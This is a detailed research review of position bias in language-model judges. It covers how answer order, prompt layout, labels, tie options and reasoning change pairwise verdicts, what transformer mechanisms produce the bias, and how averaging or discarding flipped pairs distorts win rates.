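With the passage, four of the five models showed almost no position bias. Removing it left the answers and the quality gap between them unchanged but made the correct answer harder to identify, and all five models became more biased. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the prompt without the passage also included an instruction to pick the more plausible answer if neither seemed correct. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth in bias as exponential, but three conditions without a numerical scale of uncertainty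 aren't enough to establish that.

A constant order term can't explain these results, because Phi-4's bias changed direction. It favored the second slot without the passage and the first when both answers were irrelevant. The type of text also seems to matter. When comparing two replies from an online debate forum, one of which had changed the original poster's mind, all five models favored the reply shown second, by 30 to 65 points. The researchers suggest that models have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often follows the one it rebuts.

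A judge may not see the difference between two answers even when one is correct and the other is wrong. Shaik and colleagues tested four small models on pairs from JudgeBench, which have one correct and one incorrect answer. The models flipped their choice when the order was swapped on 32% to 50% of these pairs. Each model flipped less often, on 17% to 38% of pairs, when comparing ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench. On the JudgeBench pairs where a model did not flip, it chose the correct answer only 60% to 69% of the time. The models were probably close to guessing on many of the JudgeBench pairs.

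*MedFabric* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from a test of whether models can spot medical answers with fabricated details. A model from Microsoft's Phi family chose the first answer 97% of the time. Yi-1.5-9B reached the same verdict in both orders on only 24% of pairs and was right in both orders on 10%, so its consistent verdicts were wrong more often than right. The pairs were selected to be difficult, and a fabrication can be as small as one word. One answer is clearly worse in the sense that it is false, but a judge that doesn't notice the false word has little reason to prefer the other.

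A judge can also be consistent because it sees a difference that isn't there. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, verdicts were 86% consistent on math and coding questions but 36% on humanities questions. Yet when GPT-4 graded answers to ten math questions in both orders, it judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 attempts.

### Does position serve as a fallback?

Zarei and colleagues propose that judges fall back on position when they find little else to separate two answers. They made their summaries the same length, which removed one easy basis for choosing, and required the judges to pick a winner. They also checked whether the judges flipped on the most similar pairs. To measure similarity, they turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the cosine between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

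The 3,412 pairs that flipped had an average cosine similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for the 6,188 consistent pairs. The difference is statistically detectable but tiny, and in three of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the flipped pairs were no more similar than the consistent ones. A second measure, which compares who did what to whom in each text, gave 0.375 for the flipped pairs and 0.371 for the consistent ones.

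Textual similarity is a poor measure of how close two answers are in quality, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that flips are concentrated on close pairs. Changing one number in a summary can make it false while leaving the text almost identical, as the medical fabrications show. Two summaries can also be equally good while using different facts and words. The two summaries in each pair covered the same article at the same length, so nearly all pairs were very similar, which left little variation in similarity that could explain the flips.

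The researchers concluded that flips occur because judges have too little basis for choosing across the whole set, not just in a particular subset of hard pairs. Their data are consistent with this, but they can't show it without human ratings of the summaries. Similarity mattered somewhat when judges could reply "Equal". Pairs that a judge called equal in both orders had an average cosine similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs where it named a winner both times.

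Position bias could come from a constant order term, which influences every verdict but changes the winner only when the gap between the answers is small enough. It could also be purely a fallback that the judge uses only when it finds no difference. Both explanations predict fewer flips on pairs that are far apart, so the results on the human-rated texts can't show which is right. Gemma-3-4B's many flips on such pairs could mean that its preference for the first slot outweighed a difference it had detected, or that it often detected none.

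Judges vary in how well they detect differences in quality. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a test in which judges scored 500 answers against a fixed comparison answer in both orders. Swapping the order separates each judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. DeepSeek's and Qwen's answer preferences correlated with quality gaps based on GPT-4's scores at 0.44 and 0.37. For Nemotron, whose position bias was almost three times as large, the correlation was only 0.10.

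Leaving position out of the analysis can make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. In one example from *OSCAR* (2026), a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 appeared to have a sensitivity of 0.528 until the analysis included an order term.

Both explanations also imply that a judge's narrowest decisions should be the ones that flip. Shaik and colleagues measured how strongly each judge favored its verdict over the alternative just before giving it, and used this margin to predict which pairs would flip. Among pairs where the judge had chosen the same slot, the predictor gave a pair that flipped a higher risk of flipping than one that didn't only 51% to 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. This is weak evidence against either explanation, because the judges first wrote a short justification, which may have settled the verdict and hidden their original doubt.

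People may use position in a similar way, since the paid annotators' small lean toward the second response came mostly from pairs where they rated one response only "slightly better". A more direct test for models would have the same judge score each answer separately before comparing them. If position is only a fallback, the judge's choice should hardly ever flip when the two scores are far apart, even if its position bias is strong. If position always has an influence, a strongly biased judge should keep flipping until the difference in scores is large enough to outweigh the bias.

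## How do the prompt and the answer format change the bias?

Changing the prompt can reverse a judge's position bias even when the judge and the answers stay the same. Prompts differ in how they order the source text, answers and instructions, how they label the answers, whether they allow ties, and whether they require an explanation before the verdict. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but some common advice has little evidence behind it.

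### The slot next to the article

Zarei and colleagues deliberately varied the layout. They had four open models summarize 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025. In first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite each draft until its word count was within 10% of a target, which was a tenth of the article's length. After that, the longer summary won 57%.

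Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders under forced choice. The article came before the two summaries in one layout and after them in the other, and each judge compared 1,200 swap pairs in each layout.

| Judge | Layout | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Net tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 51 first |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | 18 second |
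| GPT-5-mini | article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 4 first |
| GPT-5-mini | summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% | 32 second |
| GPT-OSS-120b | article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 13 first |
| GPT-OSS-120b | summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 1 second |
| GPT-4o-mini | article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | 7 second |
| GPT-4o-mini | summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% | 26 second |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini showed primacy in one layout and recency in the other. GPT-OSS-120b did too, but its 1-point bias with the summaries first could be chance.

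DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest bias. With the article first, it picked the first slot in both orders on 52.25% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1.00%. On the other 46.75%, it picked the same answer in both orders, so those verdicts split evenly between the slots. The first slot therefore received 52.25 + 46.75/2 = 75.6% of all verdicts.

By contrast, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 28% of pairs when the article came first, but the flips went in both directions, so the net tilt was only 7 points. Noise probably doesn't explain the flips, because GPT-4o-mini hardly ever changed its verdict between identical calls in the other layout. Order seems to have affected many of its verdicts, but the direction depended on the pair.

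GPT-4o-mini is the one exception to the pattern, since it favored the second slot in both layouts. Moving the article to the front still shifted all four judges, including GPT-4o-mini, toward the first slot, by between 14 and 70 points. If a judge's own slot preference and the effect of the article's position add up, GPT-4o-mini's own preference was about 16 points toward the second slot, and the article's position moved it about 9 points in either direction. DeepSeek-V3.1's own preference was about 16 points toward the first slot, and the article's position moved it about 35 points in either direction.

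### Closeness to the instructions

A second proposal is that judges favor the answer nearest the instructions. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the verdicts of eight open models with human preferences on three sets of answer pairs. On average, the models agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred was in the first slot, and 69.3% when it was in the second. The difference is the net tilt, about 6 points toward the second slot.

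He and colleagues point out that the second answer is closer to the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its preference. They take the result as a sign that models handle long prompts poorly. However, they never moved the request for a verdict, so a plain preference for the last answer would explain the data equally well. Their prompts also gave the full instructions before the answers, which put the first answer closer to the instructions, and ended with only a short cue, such as "Preferred Summary=".

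Results also varied widely around the average. On summaries of Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people 94% of the time when the summary they preferred came second and 28% when it came first. Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B leaned toward the first position. On a set of answers labeled for harmlessness, the six models with usable results seemed to favor the first position by about 9 points.

That last result may come from the wording of the question. The harmlessness prompt asked which response was *more* harmful. If the researchers then counted the other response as the model's preference, a tendency to answer "2" would look like a preference for the first response. In that case, the models named the second response more often than the first on all three sets, by about 11 points on average.

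The two explanations conflict where they can be compared. For the Reddit summaries, He and colleagues put the post first, then the two summaries, then the cue, and six of their eight models favored the second slot. Zarei and colleagues' article-first layout was similar, but three of four judges favored the first slot. The models, texts and wording all differed between the studies, so neither closeness to the source nor closeness to the request works as a general rule.

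### A tie option and written reflection

If judges use position when they can't tell two answers apart, letting them declare a tie should reduce the bias. Zarei and colleagues first added this option to their plain prompt, and outright flips fell in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But total disagreement, which also includes cases where a judge declared a tie in only one of the two orders, rose in six of the eight because such cases were common.

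Offering a tie option changed the verdicts even of judges that rarely used it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on one of 1,200 swap pairs, but its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. With the summaries first, GPT-4o-mini declared a tie in 0.5% of its verdicts, but the first slot's share rose from 37.2% to 59.5%, so it now favored the summary farther from the article. The two prompts differed only in their wording about ties, so the preference for the slot next to the article depends on wording as well as layout.

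The researchers then tested a more elaborate method, in which judges compared the summaries separately on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In some versions, the judge first wrote a reflection on each summary by itself, covering all four criteria without naming a winner, and then compared the summaries with both reflections in view. The researchers used the same reflections for both orders. They could measure the effect of the tie option and of the reflections by adding or leaving out each one.

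The table shows total disagreement between the two orders, as a share of swap pairs. The first column of figures gives results for the plain prompt, which asks for one overall verdict. The other columns count a separate verdict for each criterion.

| Judge and layout | Overall verdict, forced choice | By criterion, forced choice | Tie option added | Reflection added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
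| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28% | 74% | 45% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 46% | 82% | 61% | 63% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27% | 40% | 32% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 49% | 50% | 53% | 35% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25% | 33% | 19% | 41% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 24% | 34% | 22% | 39% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53% | 40% | 36% | 45% | 18% |
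| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 33% | 38% | 48% | 31% | 13% |

Alone, the tie option raised disagreement in two of the eight rows, and reflection raised it in three. Together, they produced the lowest disagreement among the criterion-level versions in every row, cutting it by 44% to 65%.

That reduction is relative to judging by criterion, which caused more flips than the plain prompt in seven of eight rows. The full method caused fewer flips than the plain prompt in seven rows, but for GPT-4o-mini with the article first, the rate rose from 28% to 36%. The comparison is rough because giving an overall verdict and giving a verdict on fluency are different tasks.

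The lower disagreement came with far fewer usable verdicts. With both reflection and a tie option, judges named the same winner in both orders on only 8.9% to 29.2% of criterion-level pairs, and declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67%. With reflection but no tie option, they named a consistent winner on 37% to 73%.

Many of these ties were on coherence and fluency, where two well-written summaries may be equal. On informativeness, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 still named a consistent winner on 54% to 69% of pairs, while GPT-4o-mini did so on only 12% to 22%. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders on any criterion, it chose the same slot both times in 42% to 51% of cases, about as often as random choice would produce.

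The evidence for the tie option is stronger than the evidence for reflection. As a baseline, Zarei and colleagues measured the share of verdicts that changed when they altered only the wording about ties. Adding the tie option to criterion-level judging changed the flip rate by more than this baseline in all 16 comparisons, though this is partly automatic because a judge that declares a tie can't flip. Adding reflection did so in only 6 of 16. The researchers had no human judgments of the summaries, so it is unknown whether people would call the tied pairs equal or whether the consistent winners are the better summaries.

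### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason first can make it more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 reason through math problems before grading answers to them, it accepted wrong answers in 6 of 20 attempts, down from 14. However, reasoning may not make a judge less sensitive to the order of the answers.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared judges that wrote a brief explanation before the verdict with judges that gave the verdict immediately. They used both the verdict and the probabilities the model assigned to the possible verdicts. They calculated a score between 0 and 1 from these probabilities to show how strongly the judge preferred one answer, and measured how much the score changed when the answers swapped places.

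They averaged both the size of the movement and its square, and the second average gives more weight to large movements. If the score moves from 1 to 0 on one pair in ten and doesn't move on the rest, the average movement and the average square are both 0.1. If it moves by 0.1 on every pair, the average movement is still 0.1 but the average square is only 0.01.

| Judge and test set | Movement, with reasoning | Movement, without | Squared movement, with reasoning | Squared movement, without |
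|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

On RewardBench, swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4o's probabilities by the same average amount with or without reasoning, but reasoning more than doubled the average squared change. With reasoning, the two averages are almost equal, so GPT-4o must have reversed its preference almost completely on 8% or 9% of pairs and hardly changed it on the others. Without reasoning, more of the effect came from partial shifts. After writing an argument for one answer, a model gives that answer nearly all the probability, which hides any doubt it had.

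Some judges need to reason before answering, so dropping the reasoning isn't a general remedy. With each pair judged in both orders, GPT-4o without reasoning was slightly more accurate on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) and slightly less accurate on MT-Bench (85.9% against 87.3%). Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench without reasoning, which is worse than guessing. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was built to reason at length before answering.

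More reasoning may also make newer judges more likely to pick a winner. Zarei and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120b once at each reasoning effort setting on the same pairs, and it declared a tie in 12.7% of verdicts at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high.

The answer format also affects some judges more than others. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on RewardBench, adding a tie option nearly doubled the average movement for Llama-3.1-8B when it reasoned first, from 0.357 to 0.683. Having Llama score both answers from 1 to 9, instead of picking a winner, cut its movement to 0.199. GPT-4o's average movement hardly changed with either format.

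Order can matter even when the judge sees only one answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had judges choose an answer's score from a list of descriptions. When the researchers rotated the list, some judges favored options in particular positions. On two of the four test sets, Gemma-3-27B chose the last of five options about 30% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first about 27% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each 20% of the time. Reordering the options changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

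### Labels and worked examples

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried several prompts on pairs of similar answers to 80 questions. The table shows position consistency for each.

| Prompt | Claude-v1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 46% | 65% |
| Assistants renamed | 56% | 51% | 66% |
| Two scores instead of a winner | 20% | 55% | 51% |
| No bias warning and no request to explain | 23% | 39% | 63% |
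| Three worked examples added | 64% | 55% | 78% |

Renaming the assistants showed that much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Under the standard prompt, it favored the first slot on 75% of pairs and the second on none. With new names, it favored the first on 11% and the second on 29%. An ordinary swap test can't separate the two biases if the first answer is always called "Assistant A", because the name stays with the first slot when the answers are swapped.

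The worked examples showed the judge one case where A was better, one where B was better and one tie. All three judges became more consistent, and GPT-4's bias toward the first answer almost disappeared. GPT-3.5 went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. But the examples did not improve GPT-4's agreement with human raters, and the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive. Zheng and colleagues decided not to use the examples by default.

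### Warnings against position bias

The most common advice, which also takes the least effort, is to add instructions to the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, recommends telling the judge that the order of the responses should not influence its evaluation, and requiring a detailed rationale before the verdict to reduce reliance on position.

Telling judges to avoid position bias has done little to prevent it. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt included such a warning, and all three judges still showed the bias. Without the warning and the request for an explanation, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on two fewer questions out of 80, Claude-v1 on one fewer, and GPT-3.5 on six fewer. The drop for GPT-3.5 might be due to the missing explanation or to chance. ChatGPT had a similar warning in the 2023 test where it changed its verdict on 82.5% of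 pairs when the answers were swapped.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports more benefit from warnings. Warnings and examples reduced bias more on questions of human preference, while asking the judge to check itself for bias worked better on factual questions. But these conclusions cover several biases together, including a tendency to follow majority opinion, so they are weak evidence about position bias. The researchers also tested these methods on the datasets where they had already found the most bias, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean.

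Warning the judge about the bias is harmless, but evaluators have no good reason to rely on it. The reason to require an explanation is that it can improve accuracy, mainly for weaker judges and on questions with checkable answers. In direct tests, worked examples made judges more consistent, and so did a tie option combined with reflection, but neither has been shown to bring verdicts closer to human ones. The best-supported finding is that layout, labels and the wording about ties can each change which position a judge favors, so evaluators need to measure the bias again after changing any of them.

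## What inside a language model produces the bias?

The order of two answers can change a verdict only if the model's calculations treat earlier and later text differently. In most language models, the causal mask and the position encoding create this difference. These design features explain how order enters the calculation, but training also affects whether the model favors the first or second answer.

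A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, giving some more weight than others. The causal mask limits attention to the token itself and earlier ones, because the model learns by predicting the next token and must not have access to it in advance.

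In a pairwise comparison, the model has access to the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. If the two contradict each other, only the second answer's representation can reflect the contradiction. The verdict comes after both answers and can draw on both, but swapping them changes the representations it draws on.

The position encoding gives the model the distance between two tokens. The most common kind, rotary encoding, rotates each token's vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. This tends to weaken attention between distant tokens.

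### Early text and nearby text

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how these two parts interact over many layers. To see the effect of the mask alone, suppose a text has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and the tokens before it. The table shows where the last token's information comes from.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
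|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The first token gains influence because its information reaches the last token both directly and through the second token, which already carries some of it. Under some limits on the model's weights, the first token's share of the influence on the last token approaches 100% as layers are added.

Position encoding has the opposite effect, favoring later text. If attention is multiplied by e^(−m) for each token of distance, the most influential token after t layers is about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 285 after 30. The bias therefore shifts toward earlier text as layers are added and toward later text as the decline gets steeper. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks they trained on data with no position bias.

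*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains why real models don't end up depending on the first token alone. It includes residual connections, which add the result of attention to each token's existing representation. The theory usually predicts a U shape, in which the beginning and end of a text have more influence than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this theory reduced the average distance between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09.

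We can't predict from a U shape which of two answers will win, since one is nearer the beginning of the prompt and the other nearer the end. If the first answer has more influence, its strengths and flaws should both count for more, which would help a good first answer and hurt a bad one. That would fit how the bias reverses with quality when models choose between résumés.

### Removing order from the calculation

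Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed how existing models handle order without retraining them. Their method, PINE, lets each answer attend to the other but keeps attention within each answer causal.

PINE also has to change the position numbers, which would otherwise show which answer came first. When it processes either answer, it treats that answer as the later of the two. For each token after both answers, including the verdict, it calculates, without position encoding, how strongly the token attends to each answer, and averages this over the answer's length. It then assigns the nearer position to the answer with the higher average. None of these steps uses the original order, and PINE repeats them in every layer, so the output must be the same whichever answer comes first. Judging with PINE takes about twice as long.

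The researchers tested PINE on RewardBench. The table shows accuracy on its reasoning questions.

| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B | 43.3% | 57.2% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
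| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Wang and colleagues describe the gain over shuffled order as 8 to 10 points in most cases, but only four of the nine judges are in that range, and the gains run from 0.8 to 11.7 points. Across the whole benchmark, the gains were smaller, at most 5.1 points, and one judge lost 1.1 points.

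Even the gains on reasoning may be overstated. A judge's accuracy in shuffled order should be close to the average of its accuracy in the two fixed orders. For four judges it is lower than both, and chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Measured against that average instead, PINE's mean gain falls from 7.1 points to about 3.5, and Qwen-1.5-72B loses almost 7 points.

PINE neutralizes the mask and the position encoding, and the verdict then no longer depends on order. This shows that order affects the verdict through those two components, but not that they determine whether a judge favors the first or the second answer. The Qwen-1.5 models share a basic design, yet on the whole benchmark the 4B model had a net tilt of 47 points toward the second answer, while the 110B model had a net tilt of 12 points toward the first.

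In another test, the researchers blocked attention between the two answers but kept the position encoding. On the reasoning questions, Llama-3-8B went from favoring the first answer by 14 points to favoring the second by 23, as expected if the mask favors early text and the encoding favors late text. But Qwen-1.5-7B's preference for the first answer grew from 8 points to 17.

A model can also be sensitive to order without a causal mask. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) tested Laya, a model in which tokens can attend to both earlier and later text. Reordering the options changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 multiple-choice questions. After the researchers retrained it with a layout that gives all options the same position numbers and blocks attention between them, the figure was 0.5%.

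### A preference for a slot or for a letter

A judge that keeps answering "A" may favor the answer shown first or the letter itself. Claude-v1's preference for the name "Assistant A", for example, can easily be mistaken for a preference for the first answer.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions in 20 models. They recorded how often a model found the correct answer when it was under each letter, and used the standard deviation across letters to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this was 5.5 points with the letters in their usual order. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the text of the chosen option.

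The researchers concluded that a preference for certain letters was a main cause of the bias and that slot preference was weaker and irregular. But removing the letters also changed how the models had to answer, and some models, including Llama-30B, still strongly preferred certain slots without the letters.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a later study as evidence that the two measures of bias have different sources. According to the paper, flip rates across the study's 41 model versions varied with accuracy and uncertainty, while the lean toward particular options varied with the model's prior preference for their labels.

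In other cases the model favors a position regardless of the letter attached to it. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose the image that best matched a request from a pool of three or four. It picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected from an even split. When Seo replaced the letters with arbitrary two-character codes, it still picked the first image 51.8% of the time.

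The larger Qwen3-VL-8B picked the first image only 27.3% of the time, so the general design doesn't determine this preference either. Its choice still changed with the order on 43% of requests. These rates aren't comparable with flip rates for pairs of answers, because each request had three orders and more than two options.

### What training adds

If the correct answer appears more often in one slot during training, a model can learn to favor that slot. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on examples where the relevant item was always first or last. Networks with a position encoding learned to favor both ends, while those with only a causal mask learned to favor the beginning. The training data determined which biases a network learned, within the limits set by its design.

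Khan and L tested how the order of options in training affects the bias. Before the experiment, reordering the options changed 25.8% of Laya's answers. They then trained Laya further on 2,818 examples. Reordering changed 11.4% of answers when the training options kept their original order and 7.2% when they were shuffled, so most of the improvement came from training on the task itself. This training may have helped partly by making Laya more confident. Before it, reordering changed 54% of answers in the least confident third of questions and 8% in the most confident third.

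A judge's bias can also change during training. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that favored the later response after its first round of training, then moved toward an even split during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

Unbalanced data can't be the whole explanation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent letter preference among Llama models of different sizes that had learned from the same data. Examples in the prompt can also add bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues moved the correct option through all four positions. Adding five worked examples raised the gap between Qwen3-1.7B's best and worst positions from 15 points to 57. The researchers suggest that some letters may have been correct more often than others in the examples, but they didn't test this separately.

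Researchers have begun to look for the bias in models' internal representations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested, and removing a pattern associated with position from the internal representations significantly reduced the bias in three of them. Two related studies provide less direct evidence. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed judges' scores by adding or subtracting internal patterns linked to seven biases, such as a preference for longer answers, but their judges scored one answer at a time. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traces how parts of the attention mechanism carry a hint that names a letter through to the model's answer. Position bias might follow a similar route, but such a hint is a different kind of influence.

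### Do people and models share a mechanism?

*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that language models, like people, best recall facts from the beginning and end of a list.

Order effects in people and language models can have different causes. Explanations of the human effects, including the time-order error, involve fading memories, limited effort or attachment to a current favorite. A language model's representation of the first answer doesn't fade while it processes the second. But a causal mask prevents the model from revising that representation, whereas a person can reread the first answer and form a new impression of it. A model that reasons in writing can partly compensate by discussing the first answer again.

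Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (*Lost in the Middle*, 2025) trained small models from scratch on memory tasks to see where the human-like patterns come from. Models that had to recall a whole list of 64 words tended to start from the beginning, and models that had to recall only the last few words showed recency. An older kind of network that also processes text in order showed primacy on the whole-list task, but T5, which can read its input in both directions, did not. Primacy also disappeared when they disrupted "attention sinks", early tokens that attract a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. The results support a general link between processing in sequence and primacy, but attention sinks play no part in explanations of primacy in people.

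Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) claim in *Bias by Necessity* to have proved that primacy is unavoidable in models with a causal mask, and they attribute the human bias to sequential processing as well.

Their theorem shows much less than this. It defines primacy as any change in output when the input is reversed, so a judge that always chose the last answer would count as showing primacy. It also assumes that the output depends on position, which is close to its conclusion.

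The supporting argument, that earlier tokens always receive more attention in total, also has a gap. It works only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared. Suppose there are three tokens, and the first attends only to itself. The second gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the first. The third gives 90% to the second and 5% each to the first and itself. The second token then receives 1.8 units of attention in total, and the first receives 1.15.

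Not all actual models show primacy. Qwen-1.5-4B strongly favored the second answer, and *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) also found that Qwen favored late positions. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect must be. When DeepSeek-V4 reasoned step by step on English multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues found a gap of only 1.5 points between its best and worst positions. The paper also argues that the number of runs needed to remove order effects exactly by averaging grows factorially with the number of items, but two answers need only two runs.

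The human experiments in *Bias by Necessity* concern anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. In the first experiment, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of a river, and the irrelevant number influenced their estimates more when it came before the background information than when it came after. This is an order effect, but it is not a preference between two options.

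The paper reports an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, within its predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. However, the means and standard deviations it gives imply about 0.79. The prediction was also loose. The formula yields only 0.05, which is then multiplied by a constant based on earlier anchoring research, and that constant has to be between 7 and 11 to produce the predicted range. In the second experiment, with 175 people, the effect was stronger when participants had to remember six digits instead of two. This suggests that limited working memory is part of the cause, and the paper lists this limit as a difference between people and language models.

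## Does judging both orders and averaging solve the problem?

Judging a pair in both orders puts each answer in each slot once, so a slot's advantage cancels out in the average. But the average win rate still understates the gap in quality between the answers, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes in both orders. If the goal is only an overall win rate, it is usually better to use the second judgment on a new pair.

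### Four procedures

Two papers from 2023 proposed most of the procedures that evaluators use with model judges. Wang and colleagues had the judge score both answers in each order, averaged each answer's scores, and picked the answer with the higher average. Zheng and colleagues suggested two alternatives. Under the "conservative" rule, which they used in their own experiments, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result is a tie. Under the "aggressive" rule, the judge compares each pair once, in random order.

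A fourth option is to discard the pairs that flip. Applying the conservative rule and then reporting a win rate "excluding ties" also discards them.

If the judge must pick a winner each time, averaging the two verdicts is the same as calling a flipped pair a tie, provided a tie counts as half a win. Averaging scores can produce a winner even when the verdict flips. Suppose a judge gives X 9 points and Y 7 when X comes first, but X 7 and Y 8 when Y comes first. X wins by 8 points to 7.5 on average because its lead when shown first was larger than Y's.

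The choice of rule can affect a large share of the data. Ai and colleagues tested eight judges on advertisements, and even the most consistent one changed 24% of its replies when the order was swapped.

### What cancels and what shrinks

If a slot adds the same number of points to any answer's score, averaging the scores removes the bias exactly. Averaging also removes the kind of order effect described by the sensation-weighting model, in which people favor the second of two good items and the first of two bad ones, because each answer gets each weight once. But averaging may not remove all the bias near the end of the scale. Suppose X deserves 9 out of 10, Y deserves 10, and the first slot adds 2 points. Scores can't exceed 10, so X gets 10 in the first slot and 9 in the second, for an average of 9.5, while Y gets 10 in both. The averages differ by half a point instead of one.

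Averaging verdicts shrinks differences much more often. In the model with an order term, an answer that is better by d = 1 would win 73.1% of the time without position bias. With a position bias of b = 1, it wins 88.1% of the time from the first slot and 50% from the second, for an average of 69.0%. With b = 3, it wins 98.2% and 11.9%, for an average of 55.1%. The average doesn't depend on which slot the judge favors, but it makes a clear difference in quality look almost like a tie. The better answer would already win most of the time without bias, so the favored slot can raise its win rate less than the other slot can lower it.

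| Procedure | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging verdicts, counting flips as half a win, or one call in random order | 73.1% | 69.0% | 55.1% |
| Discarding flips | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Pairs left after discarding | 61% | 50% | 13% |

Discarding flips instead exaggerates the quality difference. If the two calls are independent, the odds of winning both times rather than losing both times are e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d). The order term cancels, but the quality term doubles, so when d = 1, the better answer appears to win 88.1% of the time instead of 73.1%. Halving the logarithm of those odds recovers d if every pair has the same quality gap. In real data the gaps vary, and the remaining pairs mostly have large gaps, so discarding flips also changes which questions are counted.

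Shrinkage makes candidates look closer in quality than they are. It doesn't change their ranking if the judge's bias is equally strong for every candidate, because the average still rises with quality.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, reach a similar conclusion about a different format, in which a judge accepts or rejects a batch of items in one long prompt. They show that randomizing the order and averaging the results identifies the best item, given enough data and a clear enough lead. But the same procedure can be wrong about which of two groups of items is better, however much data one collects.

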